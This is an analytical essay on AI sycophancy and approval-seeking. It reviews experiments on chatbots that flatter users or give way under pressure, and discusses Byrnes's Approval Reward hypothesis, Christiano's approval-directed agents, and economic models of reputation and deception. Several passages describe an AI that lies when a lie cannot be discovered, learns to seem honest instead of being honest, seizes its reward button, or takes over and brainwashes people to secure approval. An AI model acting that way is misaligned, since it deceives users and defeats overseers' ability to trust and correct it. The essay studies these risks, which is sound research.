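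A model that changes sides isn't always flattering the user. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON Bench because its user never offers a valid reason to reconsider, so a model that stubbornly ignores good arguments would score as well as one that rightly ignores empty ones. In the debate part, the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement every round. The scoring also labels each reply separately, so it can miss a model that gives ground gradually without switching sides, which is the most important pattern to catch in a study of drift.

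*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) raises the related problem that a single flip rate would treat different behaviours as the same. In about 760,000 replays with eleven frontier models, Huang and Zhang compared each reply to a challenge with a replay that left the challenge out. Some challenges asserted the opposite answer, and others only expressed doubt. How often a model gave way to one kind was almost unrelated to how often it gave way to the other. Where a question had a right answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

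Kelley and Riedl's longer test comes closest to examining the choice between pleasing someone now and serving them later. They wrote scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but craving extreme workouts. One copy of Qwen3 235B defended the goal for ten rounds, while another copy played the user and argued for the preference. The odds that the defender sided with the preference rose by roughly 40% a round. Giving the defender a profile of the user made no significant difference. The defender gave in significantly more often when the user's arguments drew heavily on invented personal experience.

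An adviser hoping for the user's gratitude after a year of injury-free training would have reason to hold firm, so this is mild evidence that Qwen3 lacks that kind of patience. The evidence is only mild because the researchers had told the defender it could reconsider, and the user may sometimes have made a valid point. The defender also had no particular reason to expect the user to return and report an injury.

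### What would planning add?

A model that plans will accept a worse rating now if it expects enough approval later to make up for it, as the reputation-minded adviser did by criticising the coffee plan on day one. It might also agree on matters of taste for five weeks to have more influence when the loan comes up. In both cases, its reply depends on what it expects to happen afterwards.

None of these experiments varied that expectation. Jain and colleagues, Pulipaka and colleagues, and Kelley and Riedl changed what the model knew about the user or how hard the user pushed. They didn't compare a user who would return next month with one who would never return, or a claim the user could soon check with one that would stay uncheckable. A planner and a drifting model should behave differently in these comparisons, so a test for planning has to include them.

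Even if a model had been planning, most of the scores wouldn't show it. They record whether the model agreed, validated or changed sides, not how much approval it gained or lost at each turn, so nobody can tell whether it gave up approval early and regained it later. Giving up approval wouldn't be enough to show planning either, since an honest adviser also accepts bad ratings for telling unwelcome truths. A study would have to find that the model gave up approval when it stood to gain later, but not otherwise.

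These studies therefore did not detect planning, but they do not rule it out. Drift is the simpler explanation because it requires only that a model respond to its prompt, and it also explains flattery from models that had never interacted with the user.

### Do people go on trusting a flatterer?

A system that plans for users' lasting esteem will be more candid than one that drifts into flattery only if users eventually see through flattery. If they keep thinking well of a flatterer, the planning system will flatter them too.

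Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured regard in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum, where users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the effect of the supportive replies relative to the critical ones.

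| What participants reported | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

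People trusted the flattering model more, even on moral character, which includes being truthful and genuine. They also didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They called the model "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had spoken to the critical model.

The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which 801 people believed that a reply came from either another person or an AI. The supportive reply raised belief in being right by about 43% and cut willingness to repair by about 21%, and the supposed source made no significant difference to either. The researchers also found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did.

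The live experiment compared the flattering model with a critical model that was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would rather not return to a model like that, whether or not they enjoy flattery. An honest adviser would often have found some fault on both sides, so the experiment doesn't show how much more regard a flatterer gains than an adviser who is candid and fair.

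An intention to return also doesn't show that someone will return. Participants answered the question straight after the conversation, before they had acted on any of the model's advice. Someone who refused to apologise on that advice might think less of the model a month later, when the friend still hadn't called.

A longer trial addresses some of these doubts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, which makes it a fairer comparison than a model that condemns.

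Participants consistently felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the others and found it more helpful. The feeling of being understood also grew over the three weeks, faster than it did with the neutral chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so this growth can't have come from a model learning its user's tastes. In the student study, by contrast, the models had a record to draw on and became more agreeable.

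By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. Compared with the neutral group, the gap had narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, although they spent no less time with other people. Because the trial scheduled when participants returned to the chatbot, it measured lasting regard better than voluntary return.

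In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled, and choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Since a sizeable minority wanted something other than flattery, an adviser that could tell the two groups apart would have reason to treat them differently.

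These trials suggest that a planner may never regain the approval it loses by being candid. In the first section's example, candour lost 2 points of approval and gained 4 a year later, which made it the better choice at a discount factor of 0.99. But the gain depended on the founder finding out that the warning was right. If that never happens, flattery earns more approval at every discount factor. At 0.99, the founder would need about an 84% chance of finding out for candour to match flattery. Looking further ahead would therefore make a system more honest only with users who eventually learn the truth and hold the flattery against it.

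The trials covered matters where people seldom find out that flattering advice was bad. Someone told they were right in a quarrel with their sister has no year-end accounts to check that against, and may never hear the sister's side. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users' preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. Neither they nor Ibrahim and colleagues followed people until flattering advice had visibly harmed them, as the coffee plan would within months.

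## How would an innate drive for approval look ahead?

An adviser that plans for its users' later esteem has no reason to tell them unwelcome truths they can never confirm. Some people tell such truths anyway, including people who care a great deal about what others think of them. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, explains this with a drive he calls Approval Reward. On his account, the drive rewards people immediately, for thoughts as well as actions, and can still keep them working on a plan that takes fifteen years.

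Byrnes developed the idea to understand people, then asked what it would mean for future AI systems that learn the way brains do. It is still a hypothesis about people, and he says nobody yet knows how to build such a drive into a machine. But his account helps distinguish several kinds of agent that all "want approval" yet behave very differently when they could get away with a lie.

### From a real observer to an imagined one

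In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function, in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on for dozens of other things. Approval Reward is one part of that function.

Suppose Adam is talking to Zoe, whom he admires, and each is paying attention to the other. Adam feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. Friends and people he admires affect him most. With an enemy, the effect reverses, so annoying them feels good. Byrnes calls this Provocation Reward, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he suggests leaving it out of AI systems.

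The reward then spreads to situations that resemble the original one. Someone afraid of spiders gets jittery when told there is one behind the sofa, before seeing it. In the same way, Adam feels a faint version of the reward just from imagining what Zoe would think of him. Byrnes believes this happens to most people thousands of times a day.

Byrnes traces much of social life to this one drive. People seek credit and dodge blame because praise feels good in itself and blame feels bad. They follow the norms of people they admire, even when alone, because they imagine those people approving, and they call the resulting feeling pride. They also punish others who break those norms. The drive can produce flattery as easily as honesty. Byrnes lists sugar-coating, lying and sycophancy among the results when credit-seeking goes wrong, and he admits to feeling an unusually strong pull to please the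 famous people he has met.

Pride differs from most rewards used in AI because it depends on what a person is thinking as well as what they do. Byrnes lists three ways a desire can have an effect. The person may act on it and get what they want, other people may detect it and react, or the person's own reward function may detect it. He argues that pride works mainly through the third. Even if Adam hides a shabby motive from Zoe, the part of his brain that imagines her reaction can still detect it, so he has a reason to want good motives as well as a good appearance.

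The brain circuit behind all this is conjectural. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes places it in the hypothalamus and brainstem. When a signal there indicates that Adam is thinking of another person, his brain briefly stops attending to the state of his own body, and the circuit treats any feeling that comes up in that moment as the other person's. In the 2026 preprint version, Byrnes explains that the brain would need such an indirect method because it learns its concepts from scratch, as unlabelled patterns, so some mechanism has to link the pattern that means "someone is insulting me" to the innate machinery. He is confident about the general division between learned and innate parts of the brain, but he calls his specific proposals about social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Most of what follows depends on how people with such a drive behave,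 so it would still hold if the circuit worked differently.

### Why the discount factor is beside the point

An 18-year-old decides to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. If reinforcement learning with a discount factor γ explained this, γ would have to be very close to 1. As a rule of thumb, a learner looks about 1/(1 − γ) decisions ahead, so a student who made one decision a day would need a γ of about 0.9998. At one decision a second, γ would have to be about 0.999999998.

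Byrnes rejects the whole explanation because the student has never been a doctor. Training of this kind strengthens an action after a reward has followed it, and no such reward has followed this student's chemistry classes. Something must make the class attractive now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always Approval Reward: the student enjoys being someone who is going to be a doctor, tells friends about it, and imagines their admiration.

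Byrnes's second example is someone who saves for three months to buy a car. He argues that the saver is already better off while saving, even though it looks like a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Suppose going without reduces the saver's pleasure by 2 points each week and pride in the plan adds 3. The saver gains 1 point every week, before counting the car, and would keep saving even with a discount factor of 0. With the same discount factor but no pride, the saver would give up in the first week.

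The plan still extends months or years ahead, because the rewarded thought is about the future. In AI terms, the planning horizon is long although the reward is immediate. The same arithmetic applies to an adviser looking at the coffee subscription plan. If candour loses the adviser 2 points of the founder's approval and pride in being candid adds 3, the adviser gives the warning at every discount factor, even if the founder never learns that it was right. An adviser that took pride in being encouraging would praise the plan just as consistently.

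As evidence, Byrnes cites how people react when the first step of a long plan earns no approval. Some people take highly paid jobs to give the money to charity. Most listeners, he says, assume that these people are lying and really want the salary and status. The practice became more common once a community admired it. This is an anecdote, and "almost always" is Byrnes's estimate, not a measurement. Curiosity about chemistry could also make the class pleasant. But his main point requires only that thinking about the plan brings some immediate reward, and approval is a plausible candidate.

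### Three agents that want approval

An approval drive could produce at least three kinds of agent, which differ in what they count as success.

The esteem planner chooses the action with the highest expected total of real people's approval, with later approval discounted by γ. This is the reputation manager from the coffee example. It cares about what people will actually think of it and treats everything it says as a means of improving their opinion.

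An approval-directed agent chooses the action that some admired person would judge best now if they knew what the agent was about to do and why. This judgement covers the plan itself, including any part meant to stay hidden, so nobody has to learn of the action later.

Byrnes imagines an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to develop a deceptive and ruthless streak, and to learn something closer to a desire to be noticed following the rules than to pride in following them. Byrnes thinks that if the engineer pressed the button in plain view, the robot would want the button pressed and would eventually try to seize it.

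Byrnes says that Approval Reward produces both pride in what one is doing now and a desire to impress a real person in the future, which is ordinary planning towards a goal. He thinks that writers who explain most human behaviour as a pursuit of future prestige get the content of the thought slightly wrong. Someone who brings Zoe good news is usually looking forward to her being happy, and her higher opinion of the messenger afterwards is a bonus. He concedes that both theories predict much the same behaviour in daily life. Their predictions differ when an agent can secure the higher opinion without doing anything to deserve it.

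### Putting the judge inside the plan

The idea of an approval-directed agent comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Approval directed agents*, he describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after a few hours' thought, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur relies on these predictions, Hugh seldom has to rate anything himself.

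Arthur takes the future into account only through Hugh's ratings. If Hugh expects an action to turn out well in five years, he should rate it highly, and Arthur will take it without having any five-year goal of his own. In *Act based agents*, Christiano accepts that such an agent has only as much foresight as its user. He hopes to ease this limitation by giving the overseer more time, better tools and other AI systems as assistants. He also sees a benefit. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, but he won't pursue a mistaken goal against Hugh's resistance.

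Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the better choice and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 for needless caution, but still 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, waiting has an expected rating of just over 0.995, so Arthur waits. Similarly, an overseer who penalizes false reassurance heavily and needless warnings only slightly would get a more candid adviser.

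Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, set Christiano's idea beside an older one in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). The older idea deals with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Byrnes later arranged Demski's comparison as two problems with matching solutions in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA is Christiano's proposed method of training such agents, which Byrnes doesn't expect to work well.)

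| Source of the score | Agent tries to get a high score later | Agent judges the plan by the present standard |
|---|---|---|
| A utility function, which is a formula for how good an outcome is | It edits the formula so that the output is high | The current formula gives "edit the formula" a low score, so the agent leaves it alone |
| A human's evaluation | It deceives or manipulates the human | The human as they are now would reject "deceive me", so the agent doesn't |

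Byrnes's example of the bottom right-hand cell is human pride. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love to have Hugh's good opinion. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But while Alex is still considering the plan, he imagines Hugh hearing about it and being appalled. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex, which counts against it even if he is sure it would succeed. Byrnes allows that Alex may go ahead anyway if other motives outweigh the bad feeling.

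Demski names two difficulties in building such an agent. It has to rely on a learned model of the human's judgement, which may be wrong, and an agent that judges one action at a time may lose out to one that plans freely. The example of Alex shows, at most, that a capable mind can work this way some of the time. It also shows that much depends on the choice of judge, since Alex would feel proud of a kind lie if Alex's hero prized tact above truth.

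### A lie that nobody will discover

In the coffee example, the advisers recommended a free first month that attracted people who soon cancelled. Suppose the founder now asks whether the offer did any harm. Only the adviser has seen the cancellation records, which no longer exist, and nobody will ever find out. Denying the harm preserves 3 points of the founder's esteem.

The esteem planner denies it. The planner would lose esteem only if someone discovered the lie. Since that can't happen, lying serves the planner better than telling the truth at every discount factor. A more patient planner has even more reason to lie, because it gives more weight to the future esteem that the lie preserves.

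The approval-directed adviser considers what an honest person it admires would think of denying the mistake because the records are gone. The missing records don't help, because the imagined judge knows everything the adviser knows. If the judge's disapproval immediately subtracts 5 points, it outweighs the 3 points of esteem, and the adviser admits the mistake.

Like the planner, the performer lies if the denial makes it look compliant. The two would differ if the truth were going to come out later. Suppose the founder will learn about the free month in two years, long after anyone has stopped monitoring the adviser. The planner may confess now to limit the damage to its standing, but the performer has no reason to, because nobody who rewards compliance will be watching when the founder finds out.

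People are less consistent than any of these. Byrnes thinks that someone in Alex's position would feel at least a slight reluctance to lie even when sure of getting away with it, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they were caught. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the anxiety. But if human honesty depends on this kind of reluctance, it might fade in an agent that had learned from long experience that its lies go undetected.

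### Is it worse to want people pleased for longer?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes argues that for a sufficiently powerful system, wanting people to be pleased in the long term would be worse than wanting them to be pleased now.

Byrnes has in mind an AI far more capable than people that pursues a single goal by any available means. Suppose someone asks it for a plan to keep other AI systems safe. If its goal is for people to be pleased with the answer in the short term, Byrnes expects sycophancy. At best, the AI will write something convincing, whether or not the plan would work. If its goal is for people to be pleased eventually, it has time to acquire power and change the people whose opinion counts. Byrnes expects it to try to take over the world and brainwash everyone, because people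 whose minds it has altered are more reliably pleased than people who are free to judge its advice.

The argument depends on the system being able to control its judges. An adviser that can only message the coffee founder once a week can't stop the accounts from showing a loss, so caring about the founder's opinion next year may well make it more candid. As its influence grows, it could protect its reputation in other ways, such as talking the founder out of hiring an accountant or explaining the losses so well that the founder never doubts the adviser. Byrnes's prediction describes the extreme end of that range, and current chatbots provide no direct test of it.

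He doesn't think an approval-directed agent automatically escapes the problem. He would still expect sycophancy from an AI that took pride in being helpful, as most people understand the word, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing a point the other person would rather drop. For its pride to produce candour, the AI would have to admire people who keep pressing.

### Does pride survive a great imbalance of power?

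Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether approval could keep a vastly more powerful agent honest. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he presents the two sides as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A far more intelligent agent could devise lies so unlikely to be exposed that it never thought about being caught, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, the drive for approval produces cooperation among people of roughly equal power because they can catch and shame one another, but it gives no protection against an agent that nobody can catch.

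The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or of a cartoon character, and they can't be trying to manipulate a cartoon character into liking them, since it doesn't exist. The pessimist grants that such motives work for a while, but thinks they fade without real approval and a real risk of exposure, and points out that people with unchecked power over others tend to behave badly. The optimist offers the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's opinion stayed fairly sane and humble, though this is only one example and a contestable one. The optimist adds that if people's motives do fade in this way, an AI's designers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it.

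The optimist then notes that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind. Yet when he is confident he is right, he hardly worries about disagreeing with people in public, although he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. A simple fear of disapproval would produce the opposite pattern. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is protecting an image of himself as honest and correct, and would dislike failing at that even in private.

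This distinction is useful, though it rests on one man's introspection, which he says may not be typical. It also explains why caution can't replace honesty. A ruthless agent that behaved well only because it feared being caught would stop once it had a plan good enough to remove that risk.

A second worry concerns agents that have long-term goals as well as pride. The pessimist fears that the goals will gradually override the pride. An AI that wanted to respect social norms, but also wanted some outcome that the norms forbid, might nudge the norms a little each year until they allowed it. An adviser might similarly loosen what it counts as an honest answer, with each step too small to feel like a betrayal. The optimist objects that a proud agent could see where the small steps were leading and disapprove of the whole series. Byrnes no longer thinks this problem is unsolvable in principle,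 but he still sees it as a possible failure in practice, because nobody knows how strong each motive should be.

He also believes that some motives of this kind can withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way.

### Learning to seem honest first

The obvious way to give an AI such a motive is to have it seek the approval of a person who values honesty. Byrnes doubts this would work, because he expects the AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest.

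Suppose Hugh reacts to 100 answers and approves of the 60 that sound honest. Six of those 60 are lies, and ten of the 40 he dislikes are honest but clumsy. A learner that predicts Hugh's approval from whether an answer sounds honest is right all 100 times, while one that predicts it from whether the answer is honest is right only 84 times. Any method that rewards accurate prediction of Hugh's reactions will therefore favour predicting from how honest an answer sounds.

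Demski had described a general version of this problem. Suppose people label examples to teach a system what building a bridge means. The rule "whatever these people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the examples at least as well as the intended rule. More labels can't fix this, because every new label also fits the unwanted rule. Demski considers asking people to judge the system's hypotheses as well as the examples, but the system would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms they could understand.

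Byrnes doubts that developers could stop the relevant part of training after an AI has learned to win approval honestly but before it discovers deception, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest and would probably come first.

Byrnes prefers a route that begins with a desire unrelated to other people. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, he thinks a person who hates being confused may come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. He explains his own scrupulousness this way, and would like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" AI that develops the same way. He admits that part of the appeal may be familiarity, and he expects the plan to fail, though he likes the alternatives even less. An adviser that seeks Hugh's smile can get it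 with a convincing lie, but one that dislikes confusion has a reason to care whether its own explanation is right.

### What keeps an imagined judge accurate?

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, questioned the reliability of imagined approval in a comment on Byrnes's essay about approval-directed agents. A real person can object when an agent gets something wrong, but Dai saw no feedback that would correct an imagined person's approval if it drifted away from what is good. He also doubted that seeking imagined approval is a common motive in philosophy and long-term strategy, the fields that concern him most, where he thinks people are mainly trying to win the approval of other living people.

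Byrnes replied that he studies such motives to learn what a brain can do, for which a few clear cases are enough, and that he wasn't offering a plan for safe AI. Some people take pride in a virtue and act on it when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. He said that a lifetime of other people's approval has shaped this motive, but that the motive isn't a plan to obtain more approval.

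The reply defends the existence of the motive but does not answer Dai's objection. In a comment on *6 reasons*, a reader described having been "pathologically selfless" and then deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional one of their own choosing. Afterwards, they felt proud of doing things for selfish benefit. This is a single anonymous account, but it illustrates the drift Dai had in mind, in which the agent chooses a more convenient judge.

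Contact with real people would supply corrections, but it would also bring back the incentive to please them. Byrnes describes a related dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment*. If an AI keeps updating its sense of good and bad from people's reactions, it will eventually meet situations where those reactions no longer match what its designers intended. If the updating stops, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He finds both options unacceptable but tentatively prefers continued updating, because human societies already live with its risks.

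In *The sense of should*, the psychologists Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) quote Adam Smith, who thought nature had given people both a desire for approval and "a desire of being what ought to be approved of". Smith argued that people with only the first desire would care only about appearing fit for society.

Theriault and colleagues classify social motives differently from Byrnes. They define reputation-seeking as acting to win praise or avoid blame. A "sense of should" is a felt obligation to do what others expect, without aiming at any reward, as when someone suppresses a cough in a quiet hallway. Moral obligation comes from a person's own values and can oppose what others expect, as when someone tells a painful truth. They propose that the sense of should begins as anxiety about unpredictability, because defying other people's expectations makes their reactions harder to predict,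 and the brain spends energy coping with that.

Their account is a theoretical model, not an experimental demonstration. It is an alternative to Byrnes's explanation, because a sense of should could develop from general abilities to learn and predict, without a brain circuit dedicated to approval. It also suggests that an adviser could flatter out of a sense of obligation, rather than to get a good rating or as part of a long campaign. If the coffee founder plainly expects encouragement, an adviser with a strong sense of should will feel obliged to give it, even in a last conversation from which it has nothing to gain.

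### What language models pick up by imitation

Byrnes designed his account for brains, and chatbots learn differently. In *6 reasons*, he says that AI systems built by reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function. Language models are a special case because they learn so much by imitating text from people who had the drive, so they behave to some extent as if they had it too.

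This makes the three agents hard to tell apart in a chatbot. A model that admits its mistake about the free month may be reproducing how conscientious people write about their mistakes, without an imagined Hugh, a plan to win the founder's esteem, or any interest in being seen to comply. Its training text also contains much tactful evasion, which it may reproduce instead. The sharp rise in sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found during fine-tuning on example conversations is consistent with such imitation.

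Preference training then adds a different kind of reward. RLHF normally scores the reply regardless of why the model gave it, which makes the reward more like the engineer's hidden button than like pride. This reward could strengthen honest habits the model had picked up from people, or replace them with a habit of looking honest to whoever assigns the score, which would be a form of reward-seeking.

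Some researchers take the imitated behaviour as a reason for hope, while pessimists argue that it is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he doesn't expect language models to become the kind of AI that worries him most. A more capable model could imitate more faithfully how an honest person behaves when nobody is checking, but it would also be better at working out when that is the case.

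## When does honesty pay for someone who wants lasting esteem?

Pride can keep an adviser honest even when nobody will ever discover a lie. But an adviser that cares only about lasting esteem has to weigh what a lie gains now against what it may lose later if the lie is discovered. A small model gives the level of patience at which honesty becomes the better choice for such an adviser.

### A threshold for patience

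Suppose flattering a user once earns an adviser g more points of approval than telling the truth. With probability p, the user finds out before the next period and thinks less of the adviser for good, which costs v points in every later period. Economists usually write the discount factor as δ, and the value today of losing v in every later period is

v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = vδ/(1 − δ)

The adviser runs only a probability p of this loss, so honesty pays when pvδ/(1 − δ) is greater than g. Rearranged, the condition is

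δ/(1 − δ) > g/(pv)

The table gives the threshold when flattery gains 1 point now and discovery takes away 2 points each period. The last column gives the approximate effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ).

| Chance that the user finds out (p) | g/(pv) | δ must exceed | Horizon in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.98 | 51 |
| 0 | no limit | no value is enough | none is enough |

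By the same condition, with these gains and losses, an adviser with a δ of 0.9 flatters whenever the chance of discovery is below about 5.6%. An adviser with a δ of 0.99 flatters only when the chance is below about 0.5%.

An adviser that flatters in every period until the user finds out faces the same threshold, because it takes the same gamble each time. But the risk of discovery accumulates. If the chance is 1% each week, an adviser that flatters weekly has about a 41% chance of being found out within a year.

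The model assumes that the adviser knows p and can't change it, that discovery comes quickly, that the user never forgives, and that the two go on meeting. Honesty is harder to sustain if any of the last three assumptions fails. If the user finds out only after 26 weeks, the threshold for δ at a p of 0.5 rises from 0.50 to about 0.91. If the user forgives after four periods, the expected loss at a p of 0.1 is at most 0.8 points, so even a perfectly patient adviser flatters to gain 1 point. And if one user in ten leaves each week for unrelated reasons, the adviser has to multiply δ by 0.9. The result can't reach 0.98, the threshold at a p of 0.01, so at that p the adviser always flatters.

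The user must also mind being flattered. If v is 0, or if people think better of a flatterer, as participants in the chatbot trials did, no discount factor makes honesty the better strategy.

Some users mind discovering that they were flattered and others don't, and an adviser may learn which are which. Suppose half of them mind and p is 0.5. An adviser that can't tell them apart expects to lose an average of 1 point per period if discovered, which puts the threshold for δ at 0.67. If its δ is 0.7, it is honest with everyone. Once it can tell them apart, it stays honest with the users who mind but starts flattering the rest, so knowing its users better makes it less honest overall even though its patience hasn't changed.

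Confession follows a different rule, under which a more patient adviser is no more likely to own up. Suppose the adviser would lose 0.5 points in every later period by admitting that the free month was a mistake, and 2 points in each if the mistake were discovered. The adviser then does better to confess when p, the probability of discovery, is above 0.25. The discount factor doesn't change this threshold because both losses start at the same time and last equally long.

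### Credibility built up and then spent

A lie can gain more or less than 1 point. If discovery is certain and takes away 2 points a period, an adviser with a δ of 0.9 loses 18 points by lying. It will lie when the gain is larger than that and tell the truth when it is smaller. At a δ of 0.99, the threshold is 198 points. A more patient adviser therefore needs a larger gain before it will lie, but some lies may still gain enough.

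*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines how someone decides whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Since credibility is useful to anyone, even an adviser whose interests are opposed to the listener's has a reason to earn it. The paper also describes when such an adviser benefits from using that credibility to deceive the listener.

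Suppose the coffee founder's adviser secretly earns a commission from a lender. For months it answers questions about packaging, prices and delivery accurately, because a wrong answer would gain it little and might end the relationship. Then the founder asks about the £15,000 loan. The adviser recommends it because the commission is worth more than everything it expects from the founder in future. The founder would not have borrowed that much on a stranger's advice, so the accurate answers helped create the opportunity. They also gave no warning, because an honest adviser would have answered the small questions in the same way.

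A known end to the relationship causes a related problem. At the last meeting, an adviser has no later esteem to protect. If the founder knows the date of that meeting and the adviser's motives, the founder will ignore whatever the adviser says then. The adviser therefore has nothing to protect at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. Yet people do build reputations in relationships that they know will end. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) addresses this puzzle by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to a well-known game of this kind. If the founder thinks the adviser might be honest, even a hostile adviser has a reason to build a good reputation and protect it for a while.

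Lies are also rarely exposed with certainty. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque) extends Sobel's model to people who have inside knowledge of an asset and make public announcements about it. Their knowledge is imperfect, so an honest announcement can turn out to be wrong, and the public can't easily tell a lie from a mistake. Opportunists can therefore mislead the market repeatedly without anyone fully finding them out.

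Because honest advisers also make mistakes, one wrong forecast is only weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose the founder is 90% sure that the adviser is honest, and that forecasts are wrong 20% of the time from honest advisers and 50% of the time from dishonest ones. After one wrong forecast, the founder should still be about 78% sure, and two correct forecasts would bring that back to about 90%. If honest advisers never made mistakes, one wrong forecast would prove the adviser dishonest. Similarly, if a chatbot often makes innocent errors, its users have only weak evidence that any given error isn't innocent.

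### An honest adviser with a reason to lie

Sobel's dishonest adviser sometimes tells the truth for the sake of its reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that an honest adviser may lie for the same reason. One example is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but isn't soft on communism. Recommending better relations would make the analyst look soft, and officials would then discount the analyst's advice on other subjects.

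Morris's model has two periods. In each, one of two situations holds with equal probability, and an adviser has imperfect evidence about which. A good adviser wants what the listener wants, while a bad one always pushes in the same direction. The listener acts on the advice, learns what the situation was, and revises their opinion of the adviser before the second period.

Suppose the coffee founder has fixed the business and now asks, once a quarter, whether to spend more on advertising. The adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time. The founder is 80% sure that the adviser is honest, but suspects that an advertising agency may be paying it, in which case it would recommend more spending every time. If an honest adviser always reports what its evidence suggests, Morris's formulas give these results:

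| The adviser recommends | Advertising would have paid | The founder's new belief that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | Yes | 75% |
| More spending | No | 50% |
| No more spending | Yes or no | 100% |

An honest adviser that recommends spending more on advertising loses credibility even when events prove it right. In quarters when advertising would be profitable, honest advisers recommend it 75% of the time and paid advisers 100% of the time, so the recommendation is always slightly suspicious. Recommending against advertising clears the adviser of suspicion completely, even if that advice is wrong.

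The adviser in this model wants the founder to make good decisions, and it values esteem only because credibility makes its later advice count. With the numbers above, bad advice now does far more damage than a slight loss of trust, so the honest adviser lies only if the next decision matters more than about 34 times as much as the present one. Quarterly advertising budgets are unlikely to differ that much in importance. The condition is more likely to be met when the adviser expects a trivial question today and a question about selling the company next year.

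If honest advisers recommend more spending less often, the recommendation becomes a stronger sign of bias, and even the paid adviser starts to avoid it. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the first-period advice conveys no information. The founder ignores it, and the honest adviser gains no reputation by lying.

A longer relationship doesn't reliably solve this. Morris also analyses a version that continues indefinitely, in which an adviser that always told the truth would eventually earn a good reputation. But a very patient adviser loses relatively little by telling a few lies to earn it faster. In one of his examples, informative advice can break down however patient the good adviser is and however impatient the bad one is.

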